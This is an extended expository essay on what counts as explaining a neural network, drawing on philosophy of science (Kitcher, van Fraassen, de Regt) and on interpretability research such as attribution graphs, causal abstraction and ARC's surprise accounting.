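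Now suppose a researcher thinks that a certain activation holds the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher runs the network on 6, 1 and 5, where that sum is 7, records the activation, and inserts it while running the network on 2, 3 and 4. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 7 to the remaining 4 and output 11. If the activation instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the inserted value is 1 + 5 = 6, and the network will add it to 2 and output 8. The ordinary answer, 9, would suggest that the activation plays no part in the sum.

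More generally, let V be a step in the algorithm and L the activation that is supposed to carry it out. The researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on a base input, b, but sets V and L to the values they take on a source input, s. The network passes if its output matches the algorithm's for every pair of b and s in the stated set. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs match in this way for all of the algorithm's steps, including when the researcher replaces the values of several steps at once. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the outputs match.

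An algorithm that passes the test not only summarises the network's outputs but also predicts what the network does when someone interferes with its intermediate steps. A match proves less when the researcher has more freedom to choose L, the translation between activations and steps, because a complicated enough L can make almost any algorithm fit.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

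In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts.

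In the attribution graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. The word "capital" activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because they raise the scores of capital cities in general. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, reports that the model then predicted "Austin" from the combination of "Texas" and "say a capital". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used that association as well as the two steps.

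The researchers tested this by weakening groups of features in the model itself. Weakening the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital". Weakening the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Both interventions also weakened the features for saying "Austin". This is what we would expect if the model computes the state and the kind of answer separately and then combines them.

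Next they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with features from other prompts. When they put in the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", those for British Columbia "Victoria", those for China "Beijing", and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople".

These results are difficult to explain if the model relied only on a direct association. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so an association between Dallas and Austin would have kept favouring "Austin". The model must have a later stage that finds the capital of whichever place the features represent. However, some replacements changed the output only after the researchers made the inserted features unusually strong. Those cases show that the later stage can respond to the features, but they are weaker evidence about how much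 it relies on them in an ordinary run.

The same approach worked on a different kind of task. For the prompt "the opposite of small is", the researchers replaced the activations that represented the idea of an antonym with ones that represented a synonym, and the model output "little" instead of "large".

The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples come mainly from that quarter. The Dallas case therefore shows that a single output from a large commercial model can be explained mechanistically, but it gives little assurance that the method will work on a new prompt.

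### How tracing changed in 2026

Other groups took up the method quickly. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Free software such as *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, now computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Making the transcoders takes the most computing time. Barez and colleagues put this at about 3,844 hours on a high-end processor for Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized open model from Google, and they found few studies that had applied the cross-layer version.

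Some work in 2026 reduced the computation needed for tracing. Edge attribution patching, a method from 2024, estimates the effect of replacing the activation at each connection without running the model again for each one. It runs the model once on the original input and once on an altered input, calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each connection, and multiplies that sensitivity by the difference in activation between the two runs. The estimate can be poor where the effect isn't proportional to the size of the change. Researchers had mostly used such methods on sets of similar examples, but Wu and Barez adapted an improved version to trace a model's response to a single everyday request.

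Other researchers changed the models to make them easier to trace. Draye and colleagues retrained a language model so that each attention head copies from only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and fewer components carried the effect of one feature to another in its attribution graphs. Gao and colleagues trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, fewer than one weight in a hundred is nonzero, and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. Keeping the circuits this simple has so far been difficult in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

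A mechanistic explanation of a retrained model may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues' version may behave almost exactly like the original, but two networks can behave alike and work differently, which is why people wanted to look inside them. Retraining is most useful to someone who can choose which model to deploy, and less useful to someone who needs to explain what an existing model has already done.

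### Four conditions and two kinds of faithfulness

To define what researchers in this field are looking for, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation of a network must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the network and the probabilities it gives to possible next words, but not the software around the network, such as the program that picks a word from those probabilities or lets an agent search the web. A full account of the network inside a shopping agent might therefore not explain why the agent bought a particular kettle, if the purchase also depended on which pages the search tool returned.

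An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with an epistemic explanation, which may use convenient fictions to help people predict or understand. If nothing inside the model corresponded to Texas, "The model thinks of Texas" would be false as an ontic explanation, though it could still be a useful rule of thumb.

A causal-mechanistic explanation must follow the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. On a strict reading, the Dallas graph does not meet this standard, because it includes corrections for what the transcoder missed and takes attention as given. The graph is better described as a partial explanation, or what philosophers of mechanisms call a sketch, in which some steps are known and others still have to be filled in.

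An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. The Dallas explanation is clearly falsifiable. If the model had still output "Austin" after the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones, they would have had to abandon or at least weaken the claim that the state feature decides the answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's, so that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones over some stated set of inputs. For the network that adds three numbers, explanations using either order of addition are behaviourally faithful, but if the network adds the first two numbers first, only the explanation using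 that order is explanatorily faithful.

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in this way. Training rewards them for using few features, and each feature can contribute directly to much later layers. A transcoder may therefore learn to produce the right result in one step where the model takes several. This has happened in a toy network whose real circuit the researchers knew. In the Dallas case, such a bias would tend to hide the Texas step, so it's no reason to doubt that the step exists. But it could have exaggerated the direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

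An adequate explanation needs more than explanatory faithfulness. Working through the complete list of weights in order reproduces every activation exactly, so the list is perfectly faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would still not accept it as an adequate explanation, because they also want an explanation to be compact and to help people understand. A compact explanation may be in words, such as "Dallas is in Texas", so applying their definition requires someone to specify which activations count as matching those words. Causal abstraction is one way to do this.

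### Is a circuit diagram only a description?

Someone who thinks testing is enough might reply that the mechanists' complaint also applies to their own evidence. The Dallas graph shows active features and arrows between them. If a record of inputs and outputs only describes what a network does, a record of its activations also seems only to describe what happened between input and output.

This criticism is fair for a graph that nobody has tested. Such a graph comes from a replacement model, so it has the problem that Durán and Jongsma raised about using a second program to explain the first. It might contain a feature that accompanies the output without causing it, and its labels might reflect what researchers expected to find. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often presents hand-picked examples and omits failures, and that the field tends to reward explanations that persuade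 people over ones faithful to the model.

The replacement experiments answer much of it. When the researchers inserted California features, the model output "Sacramento". This showed them what the model would have done if an intermediate step had been different, which no record of the original run contained. The same kind of evidence separates the storm's real cause from the barometer. The result also supports the label "California", since the features had the effect one would expect from that label.

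A defender of testing could still object that the diagram leaves its own causal links unexplained. The experiments confirm that the arrow from Dallas to Texas is causal, but the diagram doesn't show why the Dallas pattern strengthens the Texas pattern, much as testing the shopping agent doesn't show why it goes by ratings.

Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms in biology are nested. A physiologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity, while a biophysicist explains it by how channels in the membrane open and close. Both levels count as mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on what one wants to explain or control. Likewise, someone asking why a model output "Austin" can treat an arrow in a circuit diagram as a basic step, while someone asking how the model stores facts about cities may need to explain the arrow itself.

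A tested circuit diagram explains the network's output, but it describes its arrows without explaining them. It goes deeper than the tester's account because it supports predictions about changes inside the network as well as changes to the input. It may also be narrower. For example, the Dallas graph covers one sentence, and the researchers would need further experiments to show that the model finds the capital of the state containing Chicago in the same way.

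## The view that explaining means deriving much from little

If researchers drew a separate attribution graph for every city, they would have many facts with nothing to connect them. Some philosophers think the whole point of explaining is to connect facts. On their view, to explain something is to derive it from assumptions that also account for many other things, and an explanation is better when it derives more facts from fewer assumptions.

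### Fewer facts, fewer patterns

Friedman (1974) gave this view its modern form in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*. One of his examples is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as many molecules that obey Newton's laws. Before the theory, scientists had to accept several separate laws about gases, such as that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure and that light gases spread faster than heavy ones. The theory implies all of these laws, at least approximately, so scientists have fewer independent facts to accept. Friedman thought that having fewer such facts to accept increases our understanding.

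The kinetic theory of gases doesn't explain why molecules obey Newton's laws, so someone might object that it only replaces one mystery with another. Friedman answered that it still leaves people with fewer mysteries than before. The same answer applies to an arrow in a circuit diagram that a researcher cannot explain, provided that the arrow helps to explain many outputs and not just one.

Independent facts are hard to count because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted two statements separately if someone could have good enough grounds to accept one without having good enough grounds to accept the other. But many real explanations draw on several laws that scientists accept on separate grounds, and these explanations score poorly on a strict count.

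Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is a set of sentences with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For instance, a physicist can fill in an object's mass and the forces on it, and derive how it will move. The same pattern works for a cannonball and a planet. For Kitcher, an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of arguments that derives the most of what we accept from the fewest patterns.

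On this view, a magic spell doesn't help explain why salt under the spell dissolves. A pattern of derivation that mentions the spell covers only enchanted salt. Chemists need another pattern for ordinary salt, and that one covers enchanted salt too, so they can drop the pattern that mentions the spell.

In the Dallas case, the pattern might be that the model finds the state a city is in, then finds that state's capital. The replacement experiments suggest that at least the second step works for many places. A more general example is the pair of attention heads that continues "A B C A B" with C. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites evidence that models reuse such heads in many tasks. An account of these heads therefore explains more than an account of a circuit that produces one answer.

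### Empty patterns and the wrong direction

A critic can point out that the most economical pattern derives every fact from itself. "It is raining, therefore it is raining" follows a pattern with one blank, which we can fill with any statement we accept. A slightly less obvious version is "God wills that it rains, and whatever God wills happens, therefore it rains". We could use either pattern to derive everything we know, but neither explains anything. Philosophers call this spurious unification.

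Kitcher replied that a pattern must also be stringent, meaning that it must restrict what people can derive with it. The pattern about God would have worked equally well if it had not rained. Newton's pattern allows only one path once a physicist has filled in the mass and the forces. The stringency requirement excludes the extreme cases, but it is less helpful when one theory has fewer patterns and another has stricter ones, because Kitcher did not say how much strictness makes up for an extra pattern.

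The reply also doesn't exclude the list of weights as an explanation. For the largest-number network, the pattern "these are the weights, this is the input, and arithmetic gives this output" lets us derive about 16.8 million outputs from 8,320 weights, or roughly 2,000 per weight. The pattern is also stringent, since a given set of weights and a given input allow only one output. If unification means deriving many facts from few premises, the list of weights unifies the network's behaviour very well. People who think the list explains that behaviour badly must therefore be using a different measure.

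Another objection is that unification fails to capture the direction of explanation, as the covering-law model did with the flagpole and its shadow. Kitcher replied that deriving heights from shadows works only for things that cast shadows. For everything else, we need a pattern that derives a thing's size from how someone made it or how it grew. That pattern also covers flagpoles, so we don't need the one about shadows.

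This reply assumes that the wrong pattern is less general than the right one, which is not always true. An astronomer can calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions today, or today's positions from next year's. Both calculations use the same laws and cover the same cases, but next year's positions don't explain today's. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) calls the failure to capture the direction of explanation a fatal deficiency of Kitcher's theory, and concludes that unifying power alone cannot settle whether an argument explains. Kitcher held, in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), that our judgements about causes come from our best explanations, so he could not simply appeal to causes to decide which way an explanation runs.

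For neural networks, the objection is less damaging in practice. A network's design fixes the order of its calculations, so we already know that early layers affect later ones and don't have to infer it from unifying power. Someone who wants economical explanations can also require them to follow that order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do this by requiring an explanation to be causal before they ask how simple it is.

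### Why a zip file is not an explanation

Researchers who study networks usually express the same idea in terms of compression. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argued that understanding is closely related to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we understand a series of observations if we have an explanation that is shorter than the observations and lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. Their example is a swinging pendulum. A record of its position at every moment could be endless, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce the record. Random noise has no regularity, so nobody can compress it or, in this sense, understand it.

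A complete table of the largest-number network's answers has 16.8 million rows. The sentence "it outputs the largest of the four numbers" replaces all of them. A zip program would also shrink the table, by storing repeated strings of characters only once. The zip file would reproduce every row exactly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file generally gives anyone more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are compressions that help people understand.

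That conclusion is probably right, but it relies on the notion of understanding that compression was supposed to clarify, so compression becomes only part of the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a property, local decodability, that would help to distinguish the two kinds of compression. An explanation is locally decodable if people can use a small part of it without consulting the rest. Someone who knows the rule about the largest number can immediately apply it to the row 17, 52, 3 and 40, while someone with an ordinary zip file may have to unpack a large part of it to find that row, and will then know only that row.

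### Grading explanations

Since compression is not enough, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a longer list of what they call explanatory virtues. They take these from Bayesian statistics, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel and Oppenheim. They believe an explanation with more of these virtues is more likely to be true. The virtues help researchers choose among explanations that already meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions for a mechanistic explanation.

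They consider three virtues the most important. One is simplicity, which they define as the number of things an explanation assumes, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. The choice of definition matters because a sparse autoencoder can keep the number of active features low by splitting a general feature into many special ones, even though this makes the whole list of features longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues found in 2024 that counting bits instead avoided unwanted splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the number of features.

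Another is fruitfulness, or success in predicting things that the explanation's proposer had not yet observed. The third comes from Deutsch, who thinks a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute a different goddess or a different reason for grief and still predict one winter a year. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, doesn't allow such substitutions, because each detail is needed to get the seasons right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if log Acc(E) − k(E) is at a local maximum, where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. This means no small edit to E would improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity.

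They also give a formula for co-explanation, the extent to which an explanation accounts for several observations together:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose E is the claim that a network either always outputs the largest number or always outputs the smallest, with equal probability. In ten tests, the network outputs the largest number every time. If E is true, each result has a probability of 1/2 on its own, so the product of the ten probabilities is 1/1,024. But the probability of all ten results together is 1/2, because the first result determines the rest. This is 512 times the product, a difference of 9 bits.

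Now suppose E is the rule that the network always outputs the largest number. Every probability is then 1, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. A table listing the ten answers also scores zero, for the same reason. The formula therefore measures how much one observation tells us about another when E leaves us unsure, and it cannot distinguish a general rule from a list. Only simplicity separates the two, so much of the framework depends on measuring simplicity well, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as an open problem.

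They use the virtues to grade four current methods. Clustering, the crudest, groups similar inputs or activations and uses one typical member to represent each group. This compresses the behaviour and makes testable predictions, but it doesn't show causes and may fail for unusual inputs. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better, because the same list of features has to account for all the activations at a given place in the model. But they are too easy to vary, because some features can be active without affecting the output much, and researchers often enlarge the list without a clear reason.

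Circuits score well for testable causal claims and poorly for unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain or how they fit together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They favour compact proofs most, Gross and colleagues' method of turning an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. The method rewards accuracy and simplicity, but nobody yet knows how to get informative results from it for much larger models.

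These grades are useful for finding what a method neglects. They don't give an overall ranking, because one explanation may be more accurate but less simple than another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave researchers to weigh the virtues according to their goals.

### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, has proposed measuring fit and simplicity in the same unit. Its method is surprise accounting, which it introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten coins all landing heads are worth 10. The score of an explanation is

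total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An explanation is better when it has a lower total of two kinds of surprise. The surprise of the explanation is the number of coincidences someone has to accept in giving it, and the surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still seems once the explanation is accepted.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and feeds all eight into each of its two halves. Each half has seven gates, each either AND or OR, which reduce the eight inputs to one value, and NOT gates in various places. A final OR gate combines the values from the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs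 TRUE for every input anyone tries, and the task is to explain why it always does.

Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each combination, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise.

Someone then notices that the final gate is an OR gate. It could have been an AND gate, so specifying which takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which makes each TRUE less surprising. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, and the total falls to about 107.25.

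The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each of the eight inputs enters through a NOT gate in one half but not in the other. At each of the 7 later positions, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits, 1 for each pair of positions. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree. They always have opposite values at the start, but the tendency weakens by half at each layer of gates, because nobody has yet seen a pattern in which gates are AND and which are OR. By the final gate the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78. The 15 bits therefore save only slightly more than 15, so the total hardly changes.

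The last pattern, which makes the earlier one worthwhile, is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This adds another 7 bits, 1 for each pair of gates. The two halves are related in the same way as "A and B" and "(not A) or (not B)", so their outputs are always opposite. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate must output TRUE, and no surprise remains.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
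|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

A result much better than 23 bits is unlikely, because the explanation already accounts for all the structure that ARC put into the circuit. ARC chose one half at random, made a negated copy of it and joined the two with an OR gate.

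The final explanation is a proof, but the earlier ones are what ARC calls heuristic explanations, in which a person treats everything as random except the structure that someone has pointed out. Mathematicians reason this way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Such an explanation can turn out to be wrong when someone notices more structure.

This way of scoring gives no credit for spurious unification. Someone who accepts the very short statement "The circuit always outputs TRUE" will find none of the 256 outputs surprising, but the statement itself is then a coincidence worth 256 bits, so the surprise has only moved from one part of the total to the other. The same applies to explaining the largest-number network by saying that it always outputs the largest number. The total depends on the default one chooses, however. The figure of 256 bits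 is based on each output being equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, and someone with different expectations about circuits would start from a different number.

ARC also uses the method to decide when a lookup table, which lists the answer for each input, explains a network that has memorised facts. The table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. This may be true of a network that has learned a list of random telephone numbers, since no principle connects one number to the next. If the network relies on some general pattern, an explanation that uses the pattern may have a lower total, and the table is then inferior.

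This is a sensible answer to the worry that people who want unity will impose it where none exists. Some researchers suspect that large language models are mostly collections of separate rules of thumb. If they are right, an accurate explanation of such a model would have to be long. But it is hard to know when to stop looking for a shorter explanation, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

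### A network with ten weights

ARC's answer is to compare the explanation with the process that produced the network. Generating about a million networks at random and keeping the best one applies 20 bits of optimisation, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Training is a far more efficient search, but it too selects one network from many possible ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post about a collection of very small trained networks, counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise of the explanation is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Any coincidences in the network had to come from training, so an explanation that contains no more of them than training could have produced leaves nothing unexplained.

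One of the networks has only 10 weights. Its task is to identify the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC's analysis allowed it to build by hand a version that is never wrong and that shows how the method works. It subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. To do this, it keeps two running values, p and q. After reading the first number, x, and the second, y, it has p = max(0, y − x) and q = max(0, x − y). Its score for the first number is p − q, which equals y − x, and its score for the second is q − p, which equals x − y. For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first.

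The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores is always ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the pair (x, y) falls in. In four of the regions x and y are never equal, and the network answers correctly as long as the right one of a and b is larger. The other two regions contain the pairs in which x and y are equal or nearly equal, so a and b must be almost identical there, or the network would misjudge close pairs. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured.

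It then added up the coincidences:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 weights and for whether each of 4 of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, after a rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged
- 4 bits for which of a and b is larger in each of the four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a and b in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. Storing the ten weights at the usual 32 bits each would take 320 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits is a plausible amount of optimisation to have selected the network, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC is fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully.

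The rule's main weakness is the word "plausible", because nobody can directly measure how many bits of optimisation training applied. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, but the true figure may be much lower, so an explanation that stays below the limit might still miss something.

Checking every region also fails for networks that perform more steps, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes it more or less understands the result. It has not managed this for a network with 432 weights.

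### Which length should be short?

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq questioned whether the length of an explanation should be a central concern. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, he compared himself to a seventeenth-century scholar who is looking at a Toyota Corolla and has no idea how such a thing could move. A description of every plate and cable would not help, and neither would a debate about how much detail to leave out of the blueprint. The scholar needs a basic understanding of combustion engines. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent for GPT-4, ideally a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a model.

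Jason Gross, the first author of *Compact Proofs*, replied in the same thread that this was the wrong length to minimise. Bushnaq's blueprint corresponds to the list of weights, but Gross thinks researchers should try to shorten the record of every calculation the network performs when run on all of its training data. In his view, understanding comes from compressing the explanation and not just the program.

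These lengths are far apart in the largest-number network. It has 8,320 weights. The last step of its calculation turns 32 numbers into 64 scores, which takes 2,048 multiplications. Over all 16.8 million sequences, that step alone takes about 34 billion. The list of weights seemed to unify the network's behaviour so well because it supplies few premises, but the derivations from them are very long. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides, Gross describes "I ran the model" as a completely faithful explanation that is too long to be useful for many purposes. There and in *Compact Proofs*, he measures an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible.

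Gross seems to be right about what is wrong with the list of weights, but his reply doesn't fully answer Bushnaq. He suggests that a scholar who knew about sparks and burning petrol could follow a frame-by-frame account of the moving car and would eventually accept that it can move. The only step left would be "fitting the explanation into their head all at once". But that step is the one that matters to Bushnaq, and someone could be convinced frame by frame that a car moves without knowing what an engine is.

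The two also want to compress different things. Gross's measure applies to one network and its data. Bushnaq hoped for a principle about language models as general as that of the combustion engine, which explains millions of cars of different designs, much like one of Kitcher's patterns. Another participant in the thread doubted that such a principle exists, and suspected that any really illuminating account of a language model would be tremendously complex. Bushnaq has worked on description length himself, and the host of AXRP's podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) names him as a joint first author of a paper about minimising it. He objected that researchers have little to gain from arguing about how briefly to describe a machine when they don't yet know what kind of machine it is.

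## The view that an explanation must be grasped by someone

Bushnaq objected that a person could accept every step of the frame-by-frame account of the car and still not know what an engine is. Some philosophers think this point applies to explanation in general. They hold that whether something counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking, what that person wants to know and what they can do with the answer.

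### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out one version of this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He pointed out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why he ate an apple and not a pear, why it was Adam who ate it and not someone else, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. "He was hungry" may answer the last question, but it doesn't explain why he chose an apple over a pear.

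Van Fraassen wrote a why-question as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the fact to be explained. X, the contrast class, is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including P itself. R, the relevance relation, specifies what kind of reason the questioner wants. An answer has the form "P rather than the rest of X, because A", where A bears relation R to P and its alternatives. Context determines X and R, so the same words can express different questions on different occasions. An answer is better if A is likely to be true, if it favours P over the alternatives, and if no other available answer does this better.

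Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe a network that sorts breast scans into four categories of increasing density: "fatty", "scattered", "heterogeneous" and "dense". Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. In a hospital trial, the network chose the same category as the radiologists for 90 per cent of scans.

Suppose a neural network labels one woman's scan "dense". An engineer asks why it chose "dense" over the neighbouring category, "heterogeneous", and the answer may be that a bright patch near the edge of the image tipped the scores. The patient asks why the label has changed since her last scan, which was "scattered". Perhaps her tissue has hardly changed, but the hospital has bought a scanner that produces brighter images. A regulator asks why this scan was labelled "dense" when another woman's was not, although radiologists thought the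 two equally dense. That answer may involve training data with too few scans from women like the second one.

All three answers can be true of the same output. Each contrast also determines what an answer should leave out. For instance, an answer to the engineer's question should leave out anything the network does that raises the scores for "dense" and "heterogeneous" equally.

Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the direction of explanation. In his example, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a particular terrace. Van Fraassen argued that in this context the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Most people would probably say that the builder's wish explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation R. If a questioner may treat the positions of the planets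 as relevant, astrology can supply a formally correct explanation of the date of someone's death.

This objection seems right about R but doesn't affect the contrast class. The patient can choose to ask about her last scan instead of another woman's, but whether the new scanner made a difference doesn't depend on her choice. Someone could check that by running the network on images from both machines.

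Researchers who look for mechanisms can accept that the best explanation depends partly on who it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a network's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to make a crude adjustment. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these needs to choose among explanations that are already true of the network.

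### A theory that people can work with

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt focused more on what people can do with an explanation. On his account, scientists understand something if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

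The list of weights isn't intelligible in this sense to anyone, because no one can learn its consequences without doing the arithmetic. The statement "Bright tissue raises the score for 'dense'" is intelligible to the engineer, who can foresee that an overexposed scan may get the wrong label. It may mean little to a patient who doesn't know what makes tissue look bright.

Páez takes an example from de Regt to show that knowing a cause isn't enough to understand a phenomenon. A student can correctly answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming without having any idea how. To understand the warming, the student needs some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. De Regt also thinks that standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, scientists generally considered mechanics intelligible only if bodies pushed one another by contact. After Newton's theory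 of gravitation succeeded, scientists came to regard action at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

### Explainable already, but not understood

Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding depends on the person, and conclude that it should be kept separate from explanation. They hold that understanding something requires being able to explain it, though people can explain things they don't understand. Because they accept even the full list of a network's weights as an explanation, they consider networks already explainable. They think people still lack an interpretation, which they define as the process of turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand.

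They describe several ways to make an explanation easier to grasp. One is to explain less of the network's behaviour. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|, someone who only cares about positive inputs can use the simpler rule f(x) = x. They call one explanation local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. A second way is to replace the network's function, h, with a simpler function, g, that keeps the total of (h(x) − g(x))² over the inputs small. A third is to keep the explanation and translate its terms. If it mentions an unexplained variable v, it may be enough to learn that v measures white tissue on a scan.

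Páez replies that it is either trivial or false to claim that networks are already explainable. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever causes an output, known or unknown. He thinks it is false if the claim means that someone can always give a true description of those causes. His argument that it is false relies partly on his doubtful claim that nobody can verify a network's inner weights. He would replace the word "explainable" and speak of "understandable AI".

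For Páez, understanding a network means being able to use what one knows about it. A person who understands it can predict how it would respond to a different input, fix it when it fails, or even game it. Researchers can therefore test whether people understand a network, but Páez complains that they seldom do. One survey covered 117 papers on explanations that tell people how a different input would change the output, and only 36 of those papers included a study with users.

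The studies he cites give reason not to trust an explanation just because it looks helpful. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that highlighting the parts of an image that affected a network's output did very little to help people predict its output for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gave people a system's advice with examples of how the advice would have differed in other circumstances. These people were no better than those given no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting new advice. People given rules were better at identifying the decisive factor, but not at predicting new advice.

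That last result is awkward for Páez, who favours simple models made of rules or decision trees, because predicting new cases is the kind of success he takes to show understanding. His test of understanding is therefore more convincing than his preferred way of producing it.

Much of this dispute is about whether to call the list of weights an explanation. Both sides agree that a patient, a doctor or an engineer needs something simpler. They disagree more seriously about how true an explanation must be. Erasmus and colleagues want it to describe the world accurately, while Páez accepts a simple model that is "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

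### When is a simplification true enough?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a simpler model of a network must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network perfectly, it would be the network, and nobody would need the original. Will Fleisher answered this kind of objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing such models to the idealisations that scientists routinely use. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but it helps people understand gases because, in a thin gas, the size of the molecules and the attraction between them hardly affect the pressure.

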